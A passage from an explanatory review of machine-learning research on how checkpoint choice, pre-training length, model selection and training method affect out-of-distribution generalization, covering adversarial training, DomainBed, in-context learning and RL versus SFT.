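- Waterbirds, where the link between bird type and background reverses in the test data, showed the same conflict, both with full fine-tuning and with frozen features.
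- On CivilComments, a set of online comments that models classify as toxic or not, ID and OOD performance usually both peaked and then fell, but at different epochs. The conflict was much smaller when only the last layer was trained.
- On a set of yearbook portraits from different years, ID and OOD accuracy mostly rose together, with a small conflict among the most accurate models.

The exception was predicting hospital readmissions, where the two scores mostly rose and fell together. The CivilComments results are what we would expect if full fine-tuning distorts useful features. The results on Camelyon17 and waterbirds show that the scores can conflict even when the features don't change.

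To show how earlier studies could have missed the pattern, Teney and colleagues replotted their Camelyon17 models, including only those trained for ten epochs and putting all ten networks in one plot. The models formed a vertical line, with similar ID accuracy and widely varying OOD accuracy, as in some of Wenzel and colleagues' results. The large differences between networks hid the decline within each run.

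Selecting models by ID accuracy has a similar effect. If OOD accuracy peaks at 93% ID accuracy, a study that keeps only models above 98% will miss the peak. The study may then report that ID and OOD accuracy are unrelated, or that a robustness method has no benefit, because it discarded the checkpoints where the benefit appeared. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of a 2023 benchmark. Its developers tuned every method for ID performance, obtained 98% to 99% ID accuracy throughout, and reported no correlation with OOD accuracy.

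Nobody knows how common inverse patterns are. Teney and colleagues chose their extra datasets without knowing what they would find, but those datasets all came from research on distribution shift, which probably overrepresents difficult shifts. Teney and colleagues suggest that inverse patterns become more likely as the shift grows, because more of the cues that helped on ID data become misleading.

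### Longer pre-training can make fine-tuning more harmful

The amount of pre-training can also affect how much fine-tuning harms a language model's performance. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it was up to 3% worse than the other checkpoint at following instructions, the ID task, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions, which count as OOD. Its overall performance was then about the same as that of a fine-tuned checkpoint with half as much pre-training.

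Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. The extra training comes before fine-tuning, so this is a different problem from fine-tuning for too long. OOD also has a broader meaning here than in most of the image studies. The tests measure general abilities from pre-training, so a lower score usually means that the model has lost some of those abilities, not that it relies on a cue that has changed.

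The public OLMo checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so checkpoints with more pre-training also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pre-trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, models with more pre-training lost more performance. Beyond some amount of pre-training, this loss grew faster than the original model improved, so further pre-training made the noised model worse. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models with a fixed, sufficiently high learning rate instead of adding noise.

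Their analysis of a simple two-layer linear network shows why. The network learns the strongest features of the data first and weaker ones later. Learning a feature of strength s removes an error of s² but gives noise in the weights another way to affect the output, which adds an error of 2dγ²s. Here d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. The feature therefore makes the noisy network worse if

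s < 2dγ²

With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers the error by 0.5, while learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Longer pre-training adds weaker and weaker features, so it must eventually raise the error if the noise is large enough.

Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, though the model may then learn the new task less well. When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate for ID performance on six tasks, performance on general web text still got worse with long pre-training for four of the tasks, and ID performance got worse for two. They did not see overtraining in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may need more pre-training before the problem appears, but these results aren't enough to confirm that.

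### Is the amount of pre-training to blame?

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the effect to the falling learning rate in pre-training. They argue that a lower learning rate lets the model settle in a sharper region, where small changes to the weights do more damage. Most schedules lower the rate throughout training, so its effect is hard to separate from that of more data. But SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained at a constant rate for most of pre-training, with a rapid decay at the end. Its sharpness stayed flat until the decay began and then rose steeply, as did the amount it forgot during fine-tuning.

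This is good evidence that the learning rate matters, although Rofin and colleagues say they have not proved causation. The amount of data may also have a separate effect. In Springer and colleagues' small models, the learning rate always ended at zero, and longer pre-training still increased sensitivity. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the two effects.

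Rofin and colleagues also compared fine-tuning runs at equal training loss. In four models with about a billion parameters, runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability. Matching two runs on training loss is therefore not enough to make their OOD scores comparable, because the learning rate also affects how much general ability the model loses.

Several of the researchers behind the 2025 study have since tested ways to make pre-trained models less sensitive. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from an approximation for small changes to the weights:

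increase in pre-training loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the loss bends upwards in the direction of fine-tuning. Halving the curvature should halve the forgetting, even if fine-tuning moves the weights just as far. The researchers therefore used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer designed to find weights where the loss stays low when they change slightly.

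When two 60-million-parameter models were fine-tuned on computer code to the same loss, pre-training loss rose by 0.1 for the one pre-trained with SAM and by 0.5 for the one pre-trained with AdamW, a standard optimizer. SAM learns more slowly, so its models might have forgotten less only because they were at an earlier stage of training. But when Watts and colleagues compared models with equal pre-training loss, the SAM models still forgot less. Higher learning rates and a shorter final learning-rate decay also reduced forgetting. The shortest decay they tried, 5% of pre-training, led to the least forgetting, although 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning.

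Changing the fine-tuning data can help too. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that replay significantly reduced forgetting in language models. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested replay and a gradual switch from the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss on overtrained models. Both methods kept strong ID performance and reduced the harm from overtraining. These results are consistent with the failure of replay in the 2021 image experiments. Replay preserved knowledge of the pre-training data there too, but CIFAR-10.1 tested whether a model does better on new photographs of the same classes than its CIFAR-10 accuracy would predict.

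## Which published rankings changed when training stage was controlled?

On the COGS benchmark, training an ordinary Transformer for longer cut a specialized method's lead over it from 48 points to 2. Researchers have also overturned better-known rankings in adversarial training, domain generalization and few-shot learning. Training stage was the main problem only in adversarial training. In the other two fields, the methods being compared also differed in tuning or model size, although the rule for choosing a checkpoint still affected the results.

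### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a common CIFAR-10 test, the attack can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by repeating three steps:

1. Add a small random change to each training image.
2. Adjust the change several times in the direction that most increases the network's loss, cutting it back whenever it exceeds the limit.
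3. Update the network's weights to reduce its loss on the changed images.

Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack. An attack is a different kind of shift from a new hospital or wildlife camera. It searches for the worst allowed change to each image separately for each network, so two checkpoints are tested on different images. A low robust error is therefore not evidence that a network will do well under natural shifts.

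Madry and colleagues published the original method in 2017. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a method that balances accuracy on ordinary and attacked images. The figure, which researchers generally saw as a substantial improvement, came from an early checkpoint chosen by its score on the test set. The public TRADES code stops at epoch 76, one epoch after the learning rate first drops, which is close to the best point in the run.

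Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran both methods to the end of training. With the original method, robust error dipped shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and then rose. They call this robust overfitting. With the same type of network, the robust errors were:

| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
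| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

TRADES seems 6.4 points better than the original method when its best checkpoint is compared with the end of the original method's run. At the end of both runs, TRADES is only 0.8 points better, and at the best checkpoints it is 1.8 points worse. The large advantage therefore disappears when the training stages match, and the remaining gaps are too small to establish which method is better. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match virtually all the gains from newer algorithms, although their most detailed comparison is with TRADES.

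Robust overfitting also occurred on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It also occurred when the limit applied to the total size of the change to an image instead of the change to each colour value.

| Dataset and limit | Robust error, best checkpoint | Robust error, end | Ordinary error, best checkpoint | Ordinary error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
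| CIFAR-10, total size | 28.4% | 31.1% | 11.3% | 11.0% |
| SVHN, each value | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100, each value | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, each value | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

In every row except ImageNet, error on unaltered images fell slightly while robust error rose, so a developer who chose between these two checkpoints by ordinary validation accuracy would have picked the less robust one.

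The best checkpoints in the table were chosen by their error on the test set, so their scores are somewhat optimistic. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images and chose a checkpoint by its error on attacked versions of them. With a smaller network, this checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. The large benefit of early stopping therefore did not come from choosing checkpoints on the test set.

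Adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier also remained an improvement when training stage was controlled, lowering robust error to 40.2% at the best checkpoint. Weight penalties and standard data augmentation, used alone, were no better than early stopping.

Later work found that enough extra data can nearly eliminate robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues generated new images with a model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained classifiers with TRADES for 400 epochs, using the same number of steps regardless of how many images they added. The table gives robust accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

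| Generated images | Epoch of best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.4% | 63.5% |

A million generated images add 18 points at the last epoch but only 9 when the best checkpoints are compared. Half of the apparent benefit at the last epoch therefore comes from avoiding robust overfitting, which early stopping could have prevented without new images.

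The effect of longer training also reversed when generated images were added. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, extending it from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.6% to 53.1%. This is probably because the network sees each image less often when there are more of them. In the 400-epoch runs without generated images, it saw each original image 400 times. With a million generated images, it saw each original image about 120 times and each generated image about 14 times.

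### Domain generalization

Domain generalization methods train a model on several datasets for the same task, called domains, and are meant to help it perform well on a domain that was not in training. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. A model can be trained on three of these styles and tested on the fourth.

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the simplest approach, pools the training domains and minimizes the average loss. Specialized methods add another training objective. CORAL, for instance, makes the averages and covariances of a network's features similar across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain.

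By 2020, researchers had published dozens of such methods, often reporting better results than earlier work. But they used different networks, dataset versions and ways of choosing settings and checkpoints. Some did not explain how they made these choices, so they may have used the test data to make them.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ERM with thirteen specialized methods on seven image datasets. Their benchmark, DomainBed, gave every method 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, which brought the total to 58,000 models. They also applied three selection rules to every method:

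- **Training-domain validation.** Hold out part of each training domain, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation.** Train several models with the same settings, leaving a different training domain out of each, and test each model on the domain it missed. Choose the settings with the highest average accuracy and retrain on all the training domains.
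- **Test-domain validation, or the oracle rule.** Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test domain. The rule considers only the last checkpoint for each combination of settings, so it doesn't allow early stopping.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include the oracle rule to show what better selection might achieve. They do not consider it a valid way to benchmark methods, because it uses data from a domain that is supposed to be unknown. The limit on checkpoints keeps a method from gaining an advantage by being evaluated on the test domain hundreds of times, but it may also exclude the best checkpoint in a run.

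The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains. The last two rows are for ColoredMNIST, one of the seven datasets.

| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, all datasets | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| CORAL, all datasets | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM, all datasets | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| ERM, ColoredMNIST | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
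| IRM, ColoredMNIST | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

The selection rule changed ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, while CORAL, the best method under every rule, led ERM by at most 1.8 points. A paper that used the oracle rule for its own method and training-domain validation for the baseline could report a gain of 2.1 points even if both methods were ERM. Nearly all of that difference comes from ColoredMNIST and TerraIncognita, the wildlife photographs. On the other five datasets, ERM's scores under these two rules differ by at most 1.2 points.

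On ColoredMNIST, the model-selection rule also determines whether IRM seems useful. IRM beats ERM by half a point with training-domain validation and by 10 points with the oracle rule. Training-domain validation favours models that use colour, so it may not select the settings that make IRM work.

In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's averages, CORAL beat ERM by 1.8 points under leave-one-domain-out validation, although they write that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any model-selection rule. But they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM, and they recommend either ERM or CORAL.

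RSC's developers reported that the method scored 87.8% on PACS, higher than ERM's 85.5% in DomainBed. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it was slightly behind ERM both with training-domain validation, where it scored 85.2%, and under the oracle rule. They do not identify which difference between the two studies caused the drop.

We also can't tell how much of the older methods' reported gains came from training stage, because DomainBed changed the networks, tuning and selection rules together. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 alone raised ERM's average accuracy by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead over ERM with training-domain validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that better ID performance is a major cause of better OOD performance here, so some of the gains credited to methods in earlier comparisons may have come from better networks.

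The results do not show that specialized methods are useless. Many of these methods add an extra objective with an adjustable weight, and when that weight is zero they become ERM. If the selection rule favours small weights, a method will tie with ERM whether or not larger weights would have helped on the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also stress that their negative result holds only for the datasets, networks and tuning they used.

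### Domain generalization in 2025 and 2026

DomainBed remains in use, but researchers still disagree about how to choose models. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) follows its protocol on five of the datasets and adds networks pre-trained with CLIP. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reports the oracle results as its main ones, arguing that people rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the new setting. That reasonably describes many deployments, but choosing models this way changes the problem, because the method no longer has to work on a domain with no available data.

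*Moment Alignment* also tried only five combinations of settings per method, compared with DomainBed's 20, and calls this fair because the limit was the same for all. But an equal limit can favour methods with few settings to tune, such as ERM, because five attempts are less likely to include a good combination for a method with several more settings.

Papers on some newer methods report gains over ERM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that EQRM, which aims to keep error below some level on a chosen share of domains, outperformed ERM and most other methods on average on DomainBed, but cautions that comparing methods by average performance alone can be misleading. A method designed to avoid very bad results on a few domains may be valuable even if its average is ordinary.

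The largest recent test covers models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare ERM with eight specialized methods. They tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, and chose among these using training-domain validation. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains.

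Their results are more favourable to these methods than that conclusion suggests. They report ten comparisons for training on several domains: eight in action recognition, one in diagnosing motor faults and one in judging the sentiment of video clips. Three of the eight methods had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten. One of them, MOOSA, beat ERM by 1.0 to 8.3 points. The largest gap was in fault diagnosis, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%.

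But a method's success on one task was a poor predictor of its success on another. A method called MBCD was the most accurate on kitchen videos with two of the four combinations of inputs, but came last in fault diagnosis, behind ERM. Dong and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower version of the DomainBed conclusion, in which no specialized method is reliably best but some can beat a well-tuned baseline on particular tasks.

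### In-context learning and few-shot fine-tuning

By early 2023, several studies had reported that in-context learning, which puts solved examples in the prompt instead of training on them, generalized better than fine-tuning to out-of-distribution data. Awadalla and colleagues found this in question answering, and Si and colleagues found it when they compared GPT-3 with fine-tuned RoBERTa models.

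These comparisons didn't control for model size or the amount of data. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as RoBERTa Large. Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples but fine-tuned the smaller models on full training sets.

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach et al., 2023) compared these two methods using the same OPT language models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. In the main experiments, each method had 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, two datasets about whether one sentence implies another. The OOD test used the HANS pairs in which word overlap is misleading. Each comparison was repeated with ten different sets of examples, and fine-tuning ran for 40 epochs.

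The table gives the average OOD accuracy of fine-tuning minus that of in-context learning, in percentage points. The fine-tuned checkpoints here were chosen by ID accuracy.

| Fine-tuned model | In-context model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
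| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |

The last row compares models of unequal size, as earlier work did, and in-context learning again seems more robust. When the models are the same size, that advantage disappears. The near-ties between small models are weak evidence, since those models did badly on HANS with either method. The results for models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are more informative, and fine-tuning did better there.

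The choice of checkpoint strongly affected how well fine-tuning seemed to generalize. Mosbach and colleagues compared the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy, the one with the best OOD accuracy, and the last one. Only the largest models did well on HANS when they chose checkpoints by ID accuracy, but smaller models also did well when they chose by OOD accuracy. For example, choosing by OOD accuracy gave seven of the ten runs of the 2.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on RTE an OOD accuracy at least as high as their ID accuracy. The last checkpoint was sometimes good after training on RTE but usually poor after training on MNLI.

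The paper's main figure uses fine-tuning checkpoints chosen by OOD accuracy, which favours fine-tuning because in-context learning has no checkpoints to choose from. The paper concludes that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning for the largest model, at 30 billion parameters, but the two methods were about equal at that size when checkpoints were chosen by ID accuracy. In-context learning has no general advantage whichever way checkpoints are chosen.

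Choosing a checkpoint by OOD accuracy may not require much OOD data. In three fine-tuning runs of the 13-billion-parameter model, accuracy on 50 random OOD examples correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the full OOD set. Fifty examples are enough to distinguish a checkpoint that has learned the task from one that still relies on word overlap, and some runs switched abruptly between the two. A sample this small would not separate two good checkpoints, since a score near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±14 points.

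A repeat with Pythia, another family of language models, supported the main result. With checkpoints chosen by ID accuracy on RTE, fine-tuning matched in-context learning at 2.8 billion parameters and beat it by 2 to 8 points at the other four sizes. The evidence is still narrow because both training datasets share one OOD test, and on a third task, paraphrase detection, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the more common answer.

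Mosbach and colleagues also did not repeat the question-answering experiments, so in-context learning may still have an advantage on that task. They compared out-of-distribution accuracy directly, whereas Awadalla and colleagues used effective robustness.

### What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, the method that seemed better had an advantage that wasn't part of the method: an earlier checkpoint for TRADES, different networks and tuning for some domain generalization methods, and a much larger model for in-context learning. Giving the simpler method the same advantage removed most or all of the reported lead. The older scores may still be correct, but they are better evidence about particular trained models than about methods.

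The clearest evidence about training stage comes from adversarial training, where Rice and colleagues compared checkpoints from the same runs. Mosbach and colleagues show that checkpoint choice can change the apparent size of fine-tuning's advantage, but the advantage of in-context learning disappeared because they compared models of the same size. DomainBed shows that the selection rule matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of choosing a checkpoint from the effect of choosing other settings.

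The cases also differ in whether a developer can make the better choice in practice. In adversarial training, the developer can apply the known attack to held-out ID images and needs no new data. For a shift like HANS, a few dozen labelled OOD examples may be enough. In domain generalization, the test domain is unknown by definition, so the developer has to guess which selection rule will suit it.

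## Does reinforcement learning generalize better than supervised fine-tuning when training is matched?

Developers commonly fine-tune language models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and learns from a reward. An influential paper of early 2025 concluded that RL generalizes to out-of-distribution data while SFT memorizes. Later work shows that the comparison depends on when SFT stops, which example answers it uses, and what researchers hold equal between the two methods.

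RL fine-tuning repeats three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a training question. Each complete answer is a rollout.
2. A program scores each rollout, for example with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. An update makes rollouts with better scores more likely and those with worse scores less likely.

In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, each rollout's weight in the update is its reward minus the average reward for that question, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore works best on questions that the model already gets right some of the time.

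### The original comparison

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. One is GeneralPoints, a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test, and the test prompt includes this rule. With the cards 1, 3, K and 6, a correct training answer is (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1), and a correct OOD answer is (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3.

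The other task, V-IRL, is street navigation. The model learns to give compass directions such as "north", and the OOD test requires "left" and "right" instead. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images. For the image versions, Chu and colleagues also tested a change in appearance, by training on black card suits and testing on red ones, or training in New York and testing in other cities.

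The model was first trained with some SFT so that it would follow instructions, because RL failed without it. Training then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation. The table gives OOD scores in percent.

| Task | Change in the OOD test | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, images | Card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
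| Navigation, text | Kind of direction | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | Kind of direction | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards, images | Suit colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation, images | City | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL raised every score, and SFT lowered every score. After SFT, the text navigation model got almost every step wrong under the new rule, probably because it kept giving compass directions. The evidence that SFT harms navigation in new cities is much weaker. The three scores in the last row match 3, 14 and 2 successes on 18 routes, so the decline after SFT may come from a single route.

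Equal computation did not produce equal ID performance. In the card game with images, SFT never matched RL's ID success rate, even in ten further runs with other settings, so some of its OOD disadvantage there may come from learning the task less well. RL's benefit also depended on how often the model could revise an answer after feedback from a checking program. With the same computation, RL raised OOD success in the text card game by 0.48 points with one round of checking and by 5.99 points with ten.

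In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues reported a similar contrast in a more realistic setting. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other subjects. Gains from RL carried over better than gains from SFT, but the SFT runs were short.

### An early peak in OOD accuracy

A comparison that uses only the last SFT checkpoint can miss an earlier checkpoint with better OOD accuracy. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) tracked OOD accuracy throughout SFT on the text card game, navigation, and a task where models learned to compute the rank of a matrix and were then tested on computing a determinant. As in the original comparison, RL beat the last SFT checkpoint on all three tasks. But OOD accuracy had peaked early in SFT and then declined while ID accuracy kept rising, a pattern they call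 OOD forgetting. RL mostly restored the lost OOD accuracy and rarely raised it above the earlier peak.

An earlier paper from the same project, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), gives these OOD scores for the card game:

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

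The test has 234 hands, so a score near 17.5% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5 points. Llama's decline, from 41 solved hands to 21, is larger than chance would easily explain, but Qwen's is only six hands. The gap between Llama's best SFT checkpoint and its score after RL is five hands, which is too small to show that RL can't exceed that checkpoint's score.

The best checkpoint also has an unfair advantage in this table, because Jin and colleagues chose it by its OOD test score.

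Much of the early rise came from learning the answer format. At checkpoint 10, about 80% of Llama's attempts had formatting errors and OOD accuracy was zero. By checkpoint 50, formatting errors had nearly vanished and accuracy was 12.4%. Accuracy then rose to 17.5% at checkpoint 140, even though the loss on OOD answers was rising too. The model became more likely to misread the face cards, which raised the loss, but when it read them correctly it was better at finding a formula.

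### RL from different SFT checkpoints

Jin and colleagues then started RL from many checkpoints in the SFT run. For Llama, RL improved OOD accuracy only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where ID accuracy was roughly 40% to 80%. We would expect this if RL needs a mixture of correct and incorrect rollouts. A model with too little SFT produces few correct answers to reinforce, while one with too much makes few mistakes and gives less varied answers.

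For Qwen with GRPO, they list ID and OOD accuracy both before and after RL, which lets us compare the methods at equal ID accuracy. Some of the results, in percent, are:

| Checkpoint where RL began | ID, SFT only | OOD, SFT only | ID, SFT then RL | OOD, SFT then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.1 | 19.7 | 20.6 | 16.7 |
| 500 | 32.1 | 15.4 | 32.9 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 46.6 | 14.1 | 47.7 | 19.7 |
| 900 | 47.9 | 12.0 | 49.1 | 15.0 |
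| 1,100 | 57.3 | 13.7 | 63.3 | 16.2 |
| 1,300 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 57.3 | 8.6 |
| 1,600 | 67.5 | 12.8 | 73.1 | 9.8 |

The SFT checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy solved only 20% of ID hands. RL started from checkpoint 800 reached the same OOD accuracy while solving 48% of ID hands. SFT alone reached 48% ID accuracy at checkpoint 900, where its OOD accuracy was 7.7 points lower. At about 60% ID accuracy, however, RL had no advantage. The SFT model at checkpoint 1,300 scored 18.0% on OOD hands, and the RL model started from checkpoint 1,100 scored 16.2%.

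These differences are close to the margin of error, and OOD accuracy did not fall steadily during SFT. The sweep supports neither a general advantage for RL nor the claim that an early SFT checkpoint is just as good.

### Public benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen models on data from Open-R1, an open project to reproduce the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and then applied RL on mathematics problems. The ID score is the average over six mathematics tests, where the model gets several attempts at each problem. The OOD score is the average over six tests of science, general knowledge, instruction following, safety and truthfulness.

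| Model and stage | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, highest OOD score | 59.68 | 55.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, end of SFT | 62.47 | 51.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, after RL | 62.87 | 54.64 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, highest OOD score | 48.45 | 46.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, end of SFT | 51.04 | 41.98 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, after RL | 50.82 | 43.57 |

The models seem to have had their highest OOD scores before any SFT. For the 7B model, the individual scores match those Jin and colleagues list elsewhere for the base model, and for the 3B model, they label the checkpoint as number 0. These experiments therefore show SFT weakening abilities the models already had, without the early rise in OOD scores seen in the card game.

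The averages also combine very different results. In the 7B model, instruction following fell from 61.4 to 52.1 during SFT and hardly recovered with RL. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, RL raised the score from 65.7 to 71.4, above the original 67.1. That gain is weak evidence against the view that RL only restores performance lost during SFT. All the MMLU-Pro scores are multiples of 1/70, and if the test had 70 questions, the model answered only three more correctly than it originally had.

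RL without prior SFT could sharply lower a model's scores. After 400 steps of RL, Qwen-2.5-7B's safety score fell from 74.5 to 6.5, and its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 33.9 to 15.2. Random guessing on the science questions, which have four options, would score about 25, so the model probably often failed to answer in the required format.

Jin and colleagues also looked for the weight changes that accompany OOD forgetting. We can split any weight matrix into a set of directions and a strength for each direction. Restoring the strengths from an earlier checkpoint hardly affected accuracy, whereas restoring the directions changed both ID and OOD accuracy. In a preliminary test, they prevented SFT from changing the strongest directions. At checkpoint 800 of the card game, this gave 11.5% OOD accuracy instead of 6.0%, with slightly higher ID accuracy, but at checkpoint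 1,100 it made almost no difference.

### A dip followed by a recovery

Ren and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern with long reasoning traces. In the experiments described at the start, they fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics solutions that include the exploratory reasoning before the final answer. OOD performance fell sharply in the first 20 steps and then recovered over eight epochs. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

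| Training steps | Science | Coding | Instruction following | Length of science answers (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 29.3% | 15.5% | 35.6% | 23,300 |
| 40 | 40.3% | 38.6% | 45.4% | 19,200 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 46.1% | 42.0% | 58.2% | 17,000 |
| 160 | 51.7% | 48.2% | 61.7% | 14,100 |
| 320 | 60.0% | 53.3% | 65.9% | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 63.4% | 54.5% | 68.4% | 9,000 |

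Ren and colleagues used a one-epoch run to reproduce the weak transfer that Huan and colleagues had reported. Ren and colleagues' longer runs show that at least some of that weakness came from stopping training too soon.

The early dip may come largely from the model imitating the length of the examples before it learns to use the reasoning in them, with little loss of knowledge. At step 20, its answers to the instruction-following questions averaged 28,300 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, so many must have reached the limit. In one example from step 40, the model kept finding that its approach to a geometry problem was failing but used up its tokens without settling on another. At step 640, it checked its work by a different method, found an arithmetic error and corrected it.

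In the 640-step comparison described earlier, eight passes over a small dataset worked better than one pass over a large one. Eight passes over the large dataset, with larger batches, worked better still, so variety in the examples helped once the model saw each one enough times to learn from it.

Ren and colleagues doubled training to 16 epochs to see when too much SFT harms performance. Performance on most tests held steady or improved when the learning rate declined as usual, but some OOD scores fell late in training when the rate was constant. Doubling that constant rate lowered OOD scores broadly, reduced mathematics scores and made answers longer. A developer could detect the failure at the doubled rate from ID accuracy, but not the decline in the card game, where ID accuracy kept improving.

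### Why the curves point in opposite directions

The quality and form of the example answers explain part of the disagreement. Ren and colleagues trained the same model on four datasets of about 20,000 examples. Three used the same mathematics questions, and the fourth used Countdown, an arithmetic game much like the card game, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Training answers | Science | Coding | Instruction following |
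|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning traces | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, same answers without the traces | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, short human solutions of mixed quality | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning traces | 53.0% | 43.8% | 61.3% |

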